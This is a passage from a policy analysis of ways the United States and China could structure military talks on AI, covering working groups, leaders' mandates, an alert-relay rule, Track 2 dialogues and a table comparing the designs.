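A military AI group would face the same danger, since American prosecutors might one day charge PLA officers with stealing an AI model. Because the group would sit under the economic talks, China could also suspend its work over an arms sale to Taiwan or a new rule on chips, even if the officers were getting on well. The group could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start to keep meeting if the main dialogue paused, although China could ignore that promise.

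### AI as a fixed item in military talks

The two militaries could put AI on the agenda of talks they already hold. For example, each round of the maritime safety talks could reserve a morning for uncrewed vessels. If this were a fixed item, the PLA would have to agree to it only once, rather than before each meeting. Civilians could attend that morning, perhaps an American test specialist and a Chinese arms control diplomat.

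The conduct agreements of 2014 are the best evidence for this design. Xi suggested such agreements to Obama when they met in California in June 2013, and the two defence ministries then worked out the texts. Chuck Hagel, the US defence secretary, and General Chang Wanquan, the Chinese defence minister, signed them, and the presidents announced them in Beijing in November 2014. The memorandum on encounters at first covered only ships, and the ministries added an annex on aircraft in September 2015.

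These agreements have not ended, which makes them more durable than the Strategic Security Dialogue or the cyber group. The delegations that met in Shanghai in November 2026 were still reviewing how the two sides applied the rules for encounters.

These rules may make an agreement on AI look easier than it would be, though. The officers who wrote the rules for ships could borrow from the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions and from a code that Pacific navies had adopted a few months earlier. Nobody has written a comparable code for software that steers a boat. The rules are also voluntary, and pilots have not always followed them. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. An agreed text doesn't make pilots keep their distance, but it is useful because each side can cite a specific rule when it complains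 about the other's conduct.

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents, modelled on the maritime talks, rather than adding AI to those talks. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in attending. The maritime talks meet all three conditions. So far, the 2026 AI dialogue does not clearly meet the first two, though it may meet the third.

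If the agenda item covers only boats and aircraft, it will leave out the software that helps commanders choose targets and the systems that warn of a missile attack. The PLA might agree to the item for that reason, since officers can discuss how a boat behaves at sea without discussing how a general makes decisions. A fixed item could also easily become a formality, with each delegation reading out a page of principles and no discussion afterward.

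### A joint meeting of ministers

The two countries' foreign and defence ministers could meet together, in a format diplomats call "2+2". The US secretaries of state and defence could agree on an American position beforehand, and the Chinese side would have to bring a diplomat and a military officer who had at least discussed the issues with each other.

The first Trump administration tried combining defence and civilian talks. In June 2017 Secretary of State Rex Tillerson and Defense Secretary James Mattis received Yang Jiechi, China's senior foreign policy official, and General Fang Fenghui, chief of the Joint Staff Department. China sent Fang instead of its defence minister, whose title matched Mattis's. Fang had more operational responsibility, so he was a better counterpart than protocol would have given the Americans. At the next meeting, in November 2018, Mattis and Tillerson's successor,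 Mike Pompeo, met Yang and the defence minister, Wei Fenghe. They restated their governments' positions on subjects such as North Korea and the South China Sea but produced no rules for weapons, and the format then lapsed.

A meeting of foreign and defence ministers can give a subject importance, but the ministers have perhaps half a day together and many disputes to discuss. Taiwan would usually get more of their attention than AI. The format has another problem in 2026, because Bessent and He, who run the AI dialogue, are not foreign or defence ministers. The meeting would either leave them out or grow to six principals, each with their own staff.

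### A mandate from the leaders

Trump and Xi could name the office on each side that leads on military AI. Their statement might say, for example, that the Pentagon's policy office and the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation will write procedures for incidents involving autonomous weapons, and that each will bring engineers. It should also give a date for the first meeting.

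This matters most in Beijing, where a diplomat or vice premier can ask the PLA to take part but only Xi can order it to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the AI dialogue as a whole also needs a "green light from the top in China" before officials can start talking, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). An officer who has Xi's published instruction is also safer if investigators later ask why he was discussing AI with Americans.

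Presidents have so far ordered talks without saying who should hold them. Biden and Xi did so in 2023, and China sent the head of its North America department. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, China announced the new AI dialogue as a formal result, but Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no statement of its own by July. It concludes that when leaders endorse talks without putting capable offices behind them, they get "a channel, not a process". The conduct agreements are consistent with this conclusion. Xi raised the subject with Obama, and two ministries with clear responsibility for it finished the texts in about 17 months.

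Both leaders would have to make an awkward choice. Trump would have to remove military AI from Bessent's responsibilities or tell the Pentagon to work under Bessent. Xi would have to publicly name a PLA office and accept that foreigners would then ask it questions. The statement should name offices rather than people, because many Chinese generals have disappeared from their posts. Office names can change too, and the Pentagon's main AI office has had three in five years.

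A mandate also lasts only as long as the leaders stay interested. A new president could drop it, as Trump dropped Biden's AI talks. The mandate would be more likely to survive if the named office made the meetings part of its yearly routine before the next election.

### A rule for passing on alerts

The least ambitious design would connect the AI incident channel to the military crisis lines. Anyone who received an alert about a weapon, a ship, an aircraft or a military network would have to pass it to the military line within a fixed time, perhaps 15 minutes. A military duty officer who suspected that a commercial model was involved would have to warn the AI incident channel. The person receiving the alert would only have to acknowledge it, as with the text line that Christian Ruhl proposes.

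Linking the two sets of talks would mean giving the US Treasury a phone number for the Pentagon's command centre and a duty officer available at all hours to call it. In Beijing, He Lifeng's staff would need standing permission to call a PLA duty desk directly. Someone would have to persuade Xi Jinping or the Central Military Commission to grant that permission.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University prefers a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which would make the relay unnecessary. He worries that one country's automated cyber defences might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could say that the response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style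 safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The PLA has left existing lines unanswered in a crisis, and it could do the same with a new one. A relay would at least give the caller two ways to get through.

The two countries have no precedent for either arrangement, but the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 gives some idea of what a relay could do. The Americans did not know that they had an AI incident until an analyst reread the intelligence report, so nobody would have sent an alert before then. Even afterwards, they might have kept quiet to protect their source. Feng reports that the intelligence report drew on secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, and a warning to Beijing could have revealed that the Americans were listening.

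A relay would therefore help mainly with failures that a government has noticed and is willing to admit, such as a boat that has drifted off course or an AI agent that has entered a foreign network by mistake. That is a limited set of cases, but the rule would require much smaller concessions than the other designs, because neither military would have to discuss how its software works.

### Unofficial talks

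Track 2 talks avoid the mismatch because participants don't need to hold matching offices. When Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran the Joint AI Center, no Chinese officer had an obviously equivalent job. Now that he is retired, he can meet a Chinese professor, engineer or former colonel without a protocol department having to decide whether they are equal in rank.

The best-documented series of unofficial talks began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, later led the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists two retired PLA senior colonels, a specialist in military law and a professor of human-computer interaction on the Chinese team, as well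 as "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". No official delegation on AI is known to have had such a useful mix of military and civilian expertise.

In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), participants explained that each side wrote memos early on about how AI can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, thought these were among the most valuable documents. The memos made it harder to believe people who had argued that safeguards were pointless because the other country did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead anyway.

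The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider designed many of them and wrote each accident so that either country could have caused it. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each team feared most. For the first few years the group published nothing about the dialogue, which made it easier to speak freely.

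Its main product is a glossary, for which the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42. The two teams worked out joint interpretations of 25. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* calls the results "parallel glossaries", since each team wrote its own definitions. Readers can therefore see where the two countries mean different things by "autonomy", but they won't find an agreed definition to use in a treaty.

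Shanahan joined a different series of talks around 2020. Its members worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons and then on guidelines for testing them. In December 2024 CNAS (2024) described a paper on testing military AI that appears to come from the same talks. American, Chinese and other experts had spent nearly two years on it. No one has come closer to the questions that engineers from the two militaries would need to discuss.

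Some evidence suggests that unofficial talks have influenced official texts. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed nearly the same principle in Lima seven months later, and Kahl has linked the two events.

The link is plausible, but the experts probably did not supply the idea, because the Pentagon had already adopted a broader version of it in 2022. The talks may have helped more in Beijing by showing Chinese officials that their own experts considered the sentence safe. No Chinese official appears to have confirmed this.

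Agreement among experts can also hide large differences. A former American official told DefenseScoop about a session on acceptable error rates in Shanahan's series, where a Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether that meant one dead American. He may have been joking. The same former official assumes that someone at every meeting is collecting intelligence, and doesn't mind, because an intelligence report may get the American message to Beijing faster than a diplomat would.

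Unofficial talks also suffer when relations are poor. Xiao Qian, who helped run the Tsinghua side of one such dialogue, said new sanctions made it harder and political tension had limited its progress. It has still continued, reaching 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Over the same period, the two governments held one round of AI talks, in Geneva.

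The most serious limit is that an expert's proposal still needs an official to adopt it. David Edelman, a member of the American team, told Brookings that governments have "total deniability" about the results. Experts can therefore explore ideas that officials could not, but officials can also ignore those ideas. In September 2026 Jiang, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua series, proposed that the two countries agree on what "meaningful human control" means, to keep them from using the same words for different levels of autonomy. Two months later Bessent announced that humans would be "involved" in military decisions, but he did not define the term.

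The Americans in Shanahan's series can brief the Pentagon, but it is not publicly known which PLA office, if any, hears from the Chinese members. Qi, of the Tsinghua team, writes that the next step is to break through "bureaucratic barriers" and bring the experts' findings into military decisions. The retired colonels can get round the mismatch during the meeting, but it still exists when they return home.

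### Comparing the designs

The designs can be combined. For instance, a leaders' statement could create a military working group whose first task could be to write the rule for passing on alerts. The table shows each design separately, with its most likely failure judged from precedents where any exist.

| Design | Mismatch it addresses | What the United States must concede | What China must concede | Likeliest way to fail |
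|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in a civilian-led delegation | Civilian leads cannot speak for their armed forces | The Treasury shares its talks with the Pentagon | PLA officers answer questions in a meeting that a civilian leads | The officers attend but only read prepared statements |
| Military working group under the AI dialogue | The dialogue lacks people who know military AI | The Pentagon works under a dialogue that the Treasury leads | The PLA discusses a subject it has twice refused | A dispute elsewhere stops the group, as in 2014 |
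| AI as a fixed item in military talks | Officers who command forces lack expertise in AI | The agenda stays narrow and leaves out most of the PLA's modernisation | AI comes up at every round, even when relations are poor | The item becomes a formality |
| Joint meeting of foreign and defence ministers | Diplomats and armed forces talk separately | The Treasury gives up part of its lead on AI | A senior officer with real authority attends, whatever his title | Taiwan and other disputes take up the time, and the meetings lapse |
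| Leaders' mandate naming the lead offices | Nobody knows who can speak for the PLA on AI | Trump chooses between the Treasury and the Pentagon | Xi names a PLA office in public and orders it to take part | A new president drops it, or the office does nothing |
| Rule for passing on alerts | The people who receive an AI alert cannot reach the forces involved | Officials report American errors quickly, including embarrassing ones | Civilian staff may call a PLA duty desk directly | Nobody sends the alert, or nobody acknowledges it |
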